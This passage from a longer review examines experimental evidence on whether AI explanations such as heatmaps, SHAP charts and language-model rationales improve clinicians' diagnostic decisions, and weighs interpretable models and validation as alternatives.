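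## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Experiments show fairly consistently that clinicians like explanations and that some kinds make them more willing to follow a model. The evidence that explanations improve their decisions is weaker. Explanations seem to have helped in some experiments, for instance when they marked a spot on a scan that a doctor could check by eye. In a trial with 457 clinicians and deliberately biased models, explanations did little to prevent wrong diagnoses. No trial appears to have measured whether patients do better when their clinicians see explanations as well as scores.

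### Four outcomes that studies mix

Researchers who test explanations on clinicians measure different outcomes, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings and rankings of explanations | The explanation may be wrong or useless |
| Trust | Questionnaires about trust or confidence | The model may not deserve it |
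| Agreement | How often, or how far, clinicians follow the advice | They may follow wrong advice too |
| Correct decisions | Comparison with the true diagnosis or outcome | The gain may disappear with a weaker model |

To show that explanations improve decisions, researchers have to count clinicians' correct decisions separately for right and wrong advice. In a hypothetical example, a model advises doctors whether to admit each of 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the doctors follow 70% of its advice, whether right or wrong. Persuasive explanations raise this to 90% for right and wrong advice alike. Informative explanations lead the doctors to follow 80% of the right advice but only 20% of the wrong advice.

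| Reasons shown | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Informative | 64 | 16 | 80 |

The persuasive reasons produce 12 more correct decisions, although they make the doctors worse at spotting errors. With a model that is right about only 40 patients, the same reasons would reduce the number of correct decisions from 46 without reasons to 42, while informative reasons would still produce 80. If an experiment reports only average accuracy with a good model, readers could therefore conclude that the reasons help doctors spot errors when they only persuade doctors to agree with the model.

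To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare clinicians who receive a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who receive the same prediction alone. If the comparison group receives neither, the clinicians with explanations may make better decisions simply because the prediction is good.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues made that comparison in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. The trial tested regulators' hope that clinicians who can review a model's reasoning will notice its flaws, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

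Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs could no longer supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

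Participants judged two patients without help, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. For six more patients, they also saw an AI model's predictions for the three diagnoses. Three patients' predictions came from standard models and three from biased ones, which Jabbour and colleagues had trained to make a systematic mistake. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with an explanation, a heatmap colouring the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

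| What participants saw | Change in accuracy from baseline (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the standard models improved them. Heatmaps reduced this harm by 2.3 points, about a fifth, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Even at the favourable end, more than a third of the harm would remain. With the standard models, heatmaps added 1.5 points, but the confidence intervals with and without heatmaps overlap so much that chance could explain the difference.

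The model that associated old age with pneumonia had learned to recognise age, so its heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Despite these obvious warning signs, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

To reject a biased prediction because of its heatmap, a clinician has to know that the colours show what influenced the prediction, not where the disease is. If they fall on a collarbone, she has to recognise bad reasoning and not blame a crude picture. Then she has to disregard a prediction she has already seen. The heatmap doesn't show that the model is reacting to age, which she would have to guess from the highlighted bones. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had similar trouble with flaws they hadn't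 been warned about. Doctors at Duke learned Sepsis Watch's weaknesses from experience, but Jabbour's participants each saw only three biased predictions, too few to learn a model's weaknesses that way.

### From X-rays to risk scores

A risk score based on the electronic health record usually comes with a list of features rather than a heatmap. Such a list might have made the flaw easier to find, because a LIME chart could list "age 80 or over" at the top. But many doctors would accept that entry, since old age does raise the risk of pneumonia. The model's mistake was to rely too heavily on age, so a reader would need some idea of how much weight age deserves to object.

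A forecast is also harder for doctors to check than a diagnosis. Jabbour's participants had the X-ray in front of them and could diagnose most cases correctly without help, but nobody can tell by looking at a patient whether he will be alive in a year. In this respect, a biased risk score might be harder to resist than a biased diagnosis.

Other features of the trial probably made the harm look larger than it would be in a hospital. The researchers built the biased models to fail, and a basic test on local patients should expose a model that diagnoses pneumonia by age. The participants were also answering a survey, with no patient to examine or colleague to ask. The trial's percentages apply to heatmaps on X-rays, but it is good evidence that clinicians cannot be relied on to spot a bad model from its explanations, which matters for the FDA's fourth criterion.

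### What clinicians like

Several studies of explanations for record data stop at preferences. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses. A language model had read the notes that doctors wrote when patients entered intensive care and predicted whether each patient would die in hospital. The participants saw one example of each of four explanations:

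- **LIME** coloured the words that counted most for or against the prediction.
- **Attention** coloured words according to weights inside the model itself.
- **Similar patients** showed three earlier patients with similar notes and the outcome that the model had predicted.
- **A written rationale** from GPT-4, a large language model, gave the top three reasons for and against the prediction.

Fifteen participants preferred the written rationale, 12 preferred LIME, and none ranked attention first. Some complained that attention highlighted words such as "of" and "with". The words LIME highlighted matched how 14 participants thought, and one of them approved of "intubated" and "unresponsive". Others found some of LIME's highlighted words irrelevant or repetitive. Eighteen participants agreed that the written rationale increased their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME.

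The most popular explanation was also the one with the least reason to be considered faithful to the model. GPT-4 wrote it from the patient's note and a prediction it had not made, so it could have argued just as fluently for a wrong prediction. Hou and Wang checked beforehand that the examples contained nothing obviously incorrect, and they did not ask participants to make decisions, so their survey can't show whether a clinician would notice a bad rationale or act on it.

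Clinicians may like an explanation because it agrees with them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician approved of a SHAP chart that put a blood test for heart strain at the top: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Such a chart is reassuring, but it gives the clinician little reason to change a decision. Another participant admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was, though most found the chart intuitive after a short explanation.

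In another study from 2026, 206 clinicians recruited online compared three displays of the risk that an intensive care patient would soon need a breathing tube. The displays covered ten measurements over seven hours, and the participants rated a heatmap as the most useful. The researchers also asked factual questions to check whether participants could read the displays. Such questions are a better test than a ranking, though someone can read a chart correctly and still make a poor decision. All three displays showed SHAP values, so the study did not test whether clinicians decide better with an explanation than without one.

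In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one hospital rated the SHAP explanations on seven questions, with average scores from 3.6 to 4.6. Unusually, the paper cautions against treating these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

Explanations do not reliably increase clinicians' trust, which is a little closer to behaviour than liking an explanation is. In a systematic review of clinicians' trust in AI, most studies suggested that explanations can increase trust, but three found no significant effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on how complex and coherent the explanation was.

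Trust can also rise without any gain in accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when the AI gave written reasons and highlighted regions than when it gave no explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Chanda and colleagues as finding no significant difference in diagnostic performance between types of explanation.

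### Following the advice

Some experiments measure how much advice changes a clinician's decision. A common measure is the weight of advice, which is the change in the decision divided by the difference between the advice and the initial decision. If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, receives advice to order four and settles on three, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely.

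*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) used this measure with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about vignettes before and after seeing advice in one of three forms, with six vignettes for each form. The table shows the average weight of advice by seniority, then the usability score all participants gave the system.

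| | Result only | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (in specialist training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (junior doctors) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Faculty were the most sceptical of a result shown without an explanation, but with the clinical interpretation they followed the advice about as much as residents did. The effect also varied by department. In emergency medicine, the weight clinicians gave the advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP and to 0.83 with the interpretation. In surgical departments, it rose from 0.48 to 0.50 with SHAP and to 0.58 with the interpretation, but these changes were not statistically significant.

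*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* concludes that a clinical explanation increases acceptance and suggests best practices on that basis. But acceptance is a benefit only if the advice is right. If the patient in the example needed only two units, a surgeon who moved all the way to four would get the top acceptance score of 1 while giving two unnecessary units of blood. The clinical explanation also added medical content that the SHAP chart lacked, so doctors may have responded to a good clinical argument rather than a better account of the model.

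A smaller study from Italy shows how high agreement can be when the advice is often wrong. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians in Pavia to review predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed admission to hospital. Each clinician saw ten patients. The models used features such as age, other illnesses, blood tests and findings from X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations before saying whether they agreed:

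- a SHAP chart for a gradient-boosted tree model
- a small decision tree that imitated the same model around that patient, produced by a method called AraucanaXAI
- a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that made its own prediction

The researchers chose the patients so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were. The clinicians still agreed with the predictions in 86% of cases, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones, even if they accepted every correct one. The two who described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed 90% of the time, while the three who were familiar with AI agreed 70% to 80% of the time.

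Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias. They cannot say how much the explanations contributed, because nobody judged the predictions without them. Predictions counted as "wrong" if they differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and interviews suggested that most of these cases involved borderline patients, about whom reasonable doctors might disagree. The correct predictions also came first, which may have built trust before the errors began.

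SHAP was the favourite method overall. Two clinicians who thought aloud during the survey spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each AraucanaXAI tree. The Bayesian network was rated lowest, possibly because the participants had too little training to read it. The SHAP explanations matched the black box's output in all 50 cases, so this narrow kind of fidelity did not protect the clinicians from the black box's errors.

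### Experiments in which explanations helped

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest encouraging result from radiology. In three separate sessions, 125 doctors and medical trainees from ten countries reviewed the same 50 head scans for bleeding in the brain, once without AI, once with an AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult cases with a bleed.

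The Lancet Digital Health has since published what is evidently the same experiment. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees took part, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. If a doctor's accuracy without AI were 80%, it would rise to 88%. This odds ratio includes the effect of the prediction itself, as well as that of the annotations, and leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong.

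Gaube and colleagues conclude that doctors lose more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. This may partly reflect how often the AI was right. It was right on 40 of the 50 scans, so doctors had 40 chances to reject correct advice and only ten to accept wrong advice. A doctor who rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 30% of the wrong advice would make four errors by rejecting and three by accepting, even though she was three times as likely to err when the advice was wrong. With a less accurate AI, accepting wrong advice could cause more errors than rejecting correct advice.

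An annotation on a scan helps a radiologist examine the evidence for a diagnosis, because she can look at the marked spot and judge whether there is blood in it. A LIME chart that attributes 12 percentage points of a risk score to past admissions lets her check that the admissions took place, but not whether 12 points is the right amount. Being able to examine the evidence may be why annotations helped without saving time. Yesil reports that reading with correct, annotated advice was 1.8 seconds faster per scan than reading without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

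Explanations may also improve skin cancer diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study of doctors, reports a gain in accuracy. As with the brain scans, doctors diagnosing melanoma can compare the stated reasons with an image.

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026), a study based on hospital records, 20 physicians predicted how patients with advanced lung cancer would fare on immunotherapy, drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour. An AI model made the same prediction from clinical and blood data, including smoking status, sites where the cancer had spread and a measure of general fitness. When the physicians saw the model's prediction and a SHAP explanation, their recall rose from 72% to 87% and their accuracy from 57% to 65%.

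That is a worthwhile gain, but the physicians had no support in the comparison condition, so they might have done equally well with the prediction alone. The model was also less reliable outside the centres that supplied its training data. Its AUROC for two-year survival was 0.74 on patients from those centres and 0.60 on patients from the University of Chicago. Only 20 of the 100 patients in the physicians' test came from Chicago, so the result mostly reflects how the tool works at the training centres.

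*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. It tested a deep network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians worked first with the recommended dose alone and then with an explanation of it. With the explanation, junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident.

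The explanations in that study reflected medical knowledge as well as the network's behavior. The software estimates contributions with a weighted regression much like Kernel SHAP's, and includes pairs of features. It then adds a penalty for any explanation that conflicts with medical knowledge, which changes the explanation but not the network. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and engineers revised the penalties until the specialists were satisfied.

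This probably makes the explanations more instructive for a junior doctor, who may learn from them which facts should affect the dose. It could also hide the errors that explanations are supposed to reveal. If the network had learned to recommend more insulin when a patient's blood sugar was falling, the penalties might remove that relationship from the explanation while the dose still depended on it. The same technique, applied to the pneumonia data, might have produced an explanation in which asthma raised the risk of death, while the model still predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

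### Experience and timing

Xu and colleagues' skin disease experiments tested how people respond to right and wrong AI advice when it comes with different explanations. In one experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. The AI was right about ten of the 12 photographs each person saw. Participants saw its prediction and confidence level, either alone or with one of three explanations. The table gives the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

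| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

This is close to the invented case of persuasive reasons. The written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong. They did better overall because the AI was usually right. If the same effects held for a weaker AI, the written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone when the AI's accuracy was below about 58%. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which reports on the version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, adds that people often found vague or generic reasons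 more convincing.

Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care doctors to name the disease in a photograph. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with a written explanation (17.7 points). This difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that explanations made the doctors less accurate, but there was also no sign that explanations made them more accurate.

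Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise. However, their accuracy was only 11.5% to begin with, so it could not have fallen much. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but even with its help, the doctors' first choice was correct in only a third. They may have resisted its errors partly because they were reluctant to put any of its suggestions first. Participants in the brain scan experiment similarly rejected good advice.

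A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise matters, because the students did the same task as the doctors. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. Lead author Orson Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." The help for doctors was that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

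In some studies, experience did not make doctors less susceptible to influence from the model or its explanations. In Pavia, clinicians with more years of practice tended to agree with the model more, though with only ten clinicians this could easily be chance. In the study of blood products, explanations influenced senior doctors the most. Clinicians may also differ for reasons that job titles don't capture. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested ten sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The sonographers varied in trust, reliance and performance.

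The timing of the AI's suggestion also matters. Xu and colleagues asked half of their participants to make a diagnosis before seeing the suggestion and showed it to the other half from the start. Among the doctors who received written explanations, seeing the suggestion first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. Final accuracy did not differ, but Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. A hospital could do this with a scan, but it would be harder with a sepsis alert, which is useful mainly when the doctor has not yet thought of sepsis.

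The format of an explanation can also change how often doctors follow wrong advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model advised radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, which doctors use every day, made the radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. Familiarity is therefore a poor guide to which format is safest, and so are surveys in which clinicians choose the display that best fits their habits.

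### Reviews and patient outcomes

Reviews of the wider literature have found similar results to these experiments. One meta-analysis compared AI with explanations to AI alone, across 7,706 participants, and found that explanations improved performance only slightly. The gain was larger when the comparison group had no AI. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation, by itself, made no significant difference.

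*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on the step-by-step reasoning that chatbots display, reaches a similar conclusion from clinical studies. Almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. The paper also argues that deference is not inevitable and depends on the person and the task, which fits the differences between students and doctors.

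All the experiments described here used vignettes, stored images or past patients. Clinicians at work can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and any of these might correct an error that would have counted in an experiment. They also have less time and more interruptions, so they could read explanations less carefully or skip them, as TREWS users often did.

No randomised trial appears to have compared the health of patients whose clinicians see a score with an explanation and patients whose clinicians see the score alone. Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose explanations improve 1.5% of decisions, the difference heatmaps made with the standard models in Jabbour's trial, and one in ten of those improved decisions saves a life. Mortality would then fall from, say, 10% to 9.85%, and researchers would need more than 600,000 patients in each group to detect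 the difference reliably. A trial could be much smaller if it counted correct decisions instead of deaths, such as timely treatment for patients who turn out to have sepsis, or if it concentrated on patients for whom the score and the clinician disagree.

Prelaj and colleagues are now testing their lung cancer tool on more than 2,000 new patients. If the tool proves useful, that will support using its predictions and explanations together. To find out whether the SHAP charts contribute anything, the researchers would have to give some doctors the predictions without the charts.

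## Would simpler models or better evidence serve clinicians better?

Local explanations account for a black box's scores one by one. Researchers have defended three alternatives as better answers to the demand for insight. A hospital could use an interpretable model, whose whole calculation people can follow. It could require proof that a tool works and accept that nobody knows how it arrives at its scores. Or it could tell clinicians when a score is likely to be unreliable.

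### The case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that institutions making high-stakes decisions should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Her main objection to post hoc explanations is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched everything the model computes would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, it misdescribes the model for the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell which group her patient is in.

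An explanation can also reproduce a model's scores while using different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to its scores, then claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race can approximate COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

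Rudin's argument works best against a surrogate for a whole model. A local explanation is a narrower claim and can be exactly true. For example, Avati and colleagues' ablation correctly measures how far a score falls when one code is removed, although it leaves out almost everything else about the network. The argument proves that an explanation of a complex model is incomplete, but not that every statement in it is false.

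Interpretable models also let people see what the model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If staff at an HIV clinic can see that a formula ignores housing, they know to consider housing themselves.

Models with fewer inputs are also less likely to be given wrong data. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error, compared with 7% of patients for a seven-item score such as CHA₂DS₂-VASc. Hospital software usually copies its inputs from the patient's record, which prevents new typing errors but doesn't correct those already in the record.

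### Building a short score from data

Many point scores are rounded logistic regressions, but Rudin warns that rounding tends to make them less accurate. Her group's program, RiskSLIM, searches directly for the best whole-number points. It looks for the points *b* that minimise

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*_i Σ *b*_j *x*_ij)) + λ × (number of features with non-zero points)

Here *n* is the number of patients, *x*_ij is patient *i*'s value for feature *j*, and *y*_i is 1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 otherwise. The first part is small when patients with the outcome get high totals and the others get low ones. The second part adds a penalty, λ, for every feature in the score, so a feature stays only if it lowers the first part by more than λ. Points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10.

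Twenty candidate features allow more than 10²⁶ possible scores, too many to try one by one. RiskSLIM rules out large groups of them mathematically and can solve problems with a moderate number of features in minutes. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build such a score by hand.

A related program, CORELS, finds short lists of if-then rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

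### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Rudin rejects as a myth many researchers' assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age, diagnoses and test results. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

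She also offers a reason accurate simple models might be common. Many different models often fit a limited amount of data about equally well. She calls this collection of models the Rashomon set, and if it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. The hepatitis C study described earlier fits this conjecture, because its logistic regression was about as accurate as its more complex models. The 1990s pneumonia project is a counterexample, since its neural network clearly outperformed its logistic regression.

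A Scottish study used a black box to improve a simpler model. In *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data*, Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) predicted falls and related injuries within a year among 220,341 people aged 50 or older. Their final model was a Cox regression, a standard formula for predicting when an event will happen, with weights that people can read. They designed it by training a large collection of decision trees and using SHAP to find out what the trees had learned.

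Based on the SHAP results, the researchers dropped 15 of 59 features. The new formula also let the effects of age, frailty, body mass index and neighbourhood deprivation follow curves, and let the effects of stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and some diuretics vary with age. The C-index in the table is the chance that, of two people, the one who falls sooner has the higher predicted risk. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

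| Features available | Cox model | C-index | Parameters | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Baseline | 0.715 | 73 | 0.961 |
| 59 | Guided by SHAP | 0.719 | 70 | 0.962 |
| 409 | Baseline | 0.713 | 423 | 0.846 |
| 409 | Guided by SHAP | 0.722 | 129 | 0.952 |

With 59 features, guidance from SHAP ordered four more pairs in every 1,000 correctly, a difference no clinician would notice. It helped more with 409 features, removing 304 of them and improving calibration. Having 350 extra features to choose from raised the best C-index by only 0.003, which supports Rudin's view that complexity often adds little. However, Yan and Tsaftaris compared Cox models only with one another, so their figures do not measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by giving up tree-based models. A formula with 70 parameters would also fail Lipton's strict test, because nobody could work through it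 at the bedside.

### Simple and deep models of mortality

The evidence is more mixed for models that predict death within a year. *Design of one-year mortality forecast at hospital admission based* (Blanes-Selva, Ruiz-García and colleagues, 2019) compared several models on 65,279 patients at a hospital in Valencia, Spain.

| Model | Features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 36 | 0.911 |
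| Random forest | 36 | 0.902 |
| Neural network | 36 | 0.885 |
| PROFUND, a point score | 9 | 0.739 |
| Adapted version of a score by Buurman and colleagues | 4 | 0.681 |

The boosted trees outperform the point scores by enough to matter in practice. Of 1,000 such patients, about 124 die within a year. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the trees would flag 107 of the patients who die and 169 of the survivors, while PROFUND would flag 101 of the patients who die and 408 of the survivors. A palliative care team using PROFUND would read more than 200 extra charts and still miss a few more of the patients who die.

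But the comparison put the short scores at a disadvantage. Both use the Barthel index, a measure of how well patients manage everyday tasks, and 86% of these patients had no result for it. PROFUND's developers designed it for people with several chronic diseases, and the other score originally predicted death within 90 days. The researchers also didn't test a logistic regression with all 36 features, which would have been a fairer comparison.

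Blanes-Selva and colleagues describe their boosted trees as more interpretable than Avati and colleagues' deep network because they use fewer features and consist of decision trees. But a boosted-tree model is still a black box, like Epic's second sepsis model.

They also cite HOMR, a logistic regression that reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.92 in Canada. Avati and colleagues' network reached 0.87 for patients in hospital. The comparison is rough because the patients differed and the network probably had the harder task. Its data contained no deaths in the first three months, which are probably the easiest to predict. HOMR would also be hard to calculate by hand, since two of its ten features combine 15 and 70 items. Still, the figures are no evidence that the deep network's complexity made it more accurate.

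### Images and free text

Complex models have a clear advantage when the raw data are pixels, sounds or sentences. A single pixel means little by itself, so a simple formula with a weight for each pixel would predict poorly. Similarly, a formula that gives each word a separate weight might raise a patient's estimated risk because "brain" and "tumor" appear in the sentence "No brain tumor."

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains with images, but she denies that the networks have to be black boxes. Her group built one that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the black-box networks it was adapted from. A user can see which matches produced the answer, but not why those parts scored as similar.

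The stricter of Rudin's two proposed rules for black-box models would forbid them for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the burden of proof falls on whoever deploys the black box, and such a rule would almost end the use of black boxes in these decisions. The rule would be difficult to apply because failing to find a good simple model does not prove that none exists.

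Her weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then see how much accuracy, if any, it gains from a black box. In Valencia, for example, it would have learned how a logistic regression with 36 features compares with the boosted trees.

Companies have little reason to offer interpretable models voluntarily. Rudin points out that a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could copy the formula, and she suggests paying developers a lump sum to release a model to the public. Interpretable models also take more expert time and computing to build, and many organisations have nobody trained to build them.

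### A study of trees and forests

Clinicians may not benefit from an interpretable model if they see only part of it. Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues compared explanations of a decision tree, which they classed as transparent, with explanations of a random forest, which averages many trees (*On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, 2025). Both models used blood tests and other measurements to predict an inflammatory liver disease that doctors normally confirm by biopsy. The AUROC was 0.72 for the forest, 0.69 for a logistic regression and 0.64 for the tree.

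Eleven practitioners, most of them specialists in digestive diseases, rated the explanations on five statements, such as whether they made medical sense. The two models' ratings did not differ significantly on any statement. Babakov and colleagues conclude that the forest, which was more accurate, is the better choice.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The practitioners gave 10 sets of ratings for the tree and 14 for the forest, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. All the predictions were correct, so the study couldn't show whether the tree made errors easier to spot. The tree was up to ten levels deep, and participants never saw all of it. They saw a SHAP chart and a short text for both models, and the tree's text only added cut-offs, such as a blood sugar measure "greater than 4% and less than 7%". Babakov and colleagues therefore compared two similar local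 explanations and didn't test whether a model people can follow works better than one they can't.

Many of the decision tree's cut-offs, including those for platelets and total protein, made little medical sense, but none of the practitioners asked about them. The researchers suspect that the practitioners read only the names of the features and whether each raised or lowered the risk. If so, an interpretable model is most useful to people with time to study it, such as developers and the hospital committee that approves it.

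### Proof instead of understanding

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. An experienced doctor's judgement can be just as opaque, because she may not know which signs led her to it.

Treatments based on convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials proved the theory wrong. Many people also expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease. But in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed lung cancer more often and died at a higher rate than those who did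 not.

On this view, a hospital should treat a prediction model like a drug. It should approve the model for a specific use, compare it with current practice in a trial that measures benefits to patients, and keep checking it afterwards. Choosing a less accurate model because people can read it would leave some patients undiagnosed. Doctors may also mistake a readable model's weights for causal effects.

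In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also favour validation, because they think current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions about individual patients transparent or reduce bias. Experiments with clinicians since then have mostly supported their view.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a pill contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model's accuracy depends on local patients and how staff keep records. The first Epic sepsis model did much worse in outside tests than its maker had reported. A hospital therefore needs results from its own patients, and new results when its practice changes.

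A test may also fail to measure what matters. In the pneumonia project, ordinary accuracy figures did not show the asthma pattern, but a readable model did, without putting anyone at risk. A trial in which doctors acted on the scores could also have exposed the danger, but only by sending some asthma patients home.

### What an average leaves out

Even excellent test results describe groups, but a clinician has to decide about one patient. Suppose a model is right about 90% of 1,000 patients, including 95% of the 900 with ordinary records but only 45% of the 100 with chronic lung disease. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will trust the model with a lung patient, even though it is less accurate than a coin toss for that group.

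Reporting results separately for lung patients would solve this problem, and a good validation study does this. But testers can check only the groups they think of, and results for small groups are uncertain. A patient who has lung disease and a transplant and takes a rarely prescribed drug may not resemble anyone in the test data.

Supporters of validation can reply that drug trials also report averages, and doctors still use them to treat individuals. But a prescriber often knows enough about how a drug works to adjust treatment for a particular patient, and a black-box score gives her no comparable knowledge. For example, if she knows that the kidneys remove a drug from the body, she can lower the dose for a patient with kidney failure.

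An accurate model also does not guarantee accurate decisions. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judging possible skin cancers were right in 53% of cases on their own and 67% with an AI's help, but the AI alone did better than both. With its help, their accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on every case the AI got wrong. In principle, a less accurate model could lead to better decisions if its users knew when to ignore it.

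### Telling clinicians when to doubt a score

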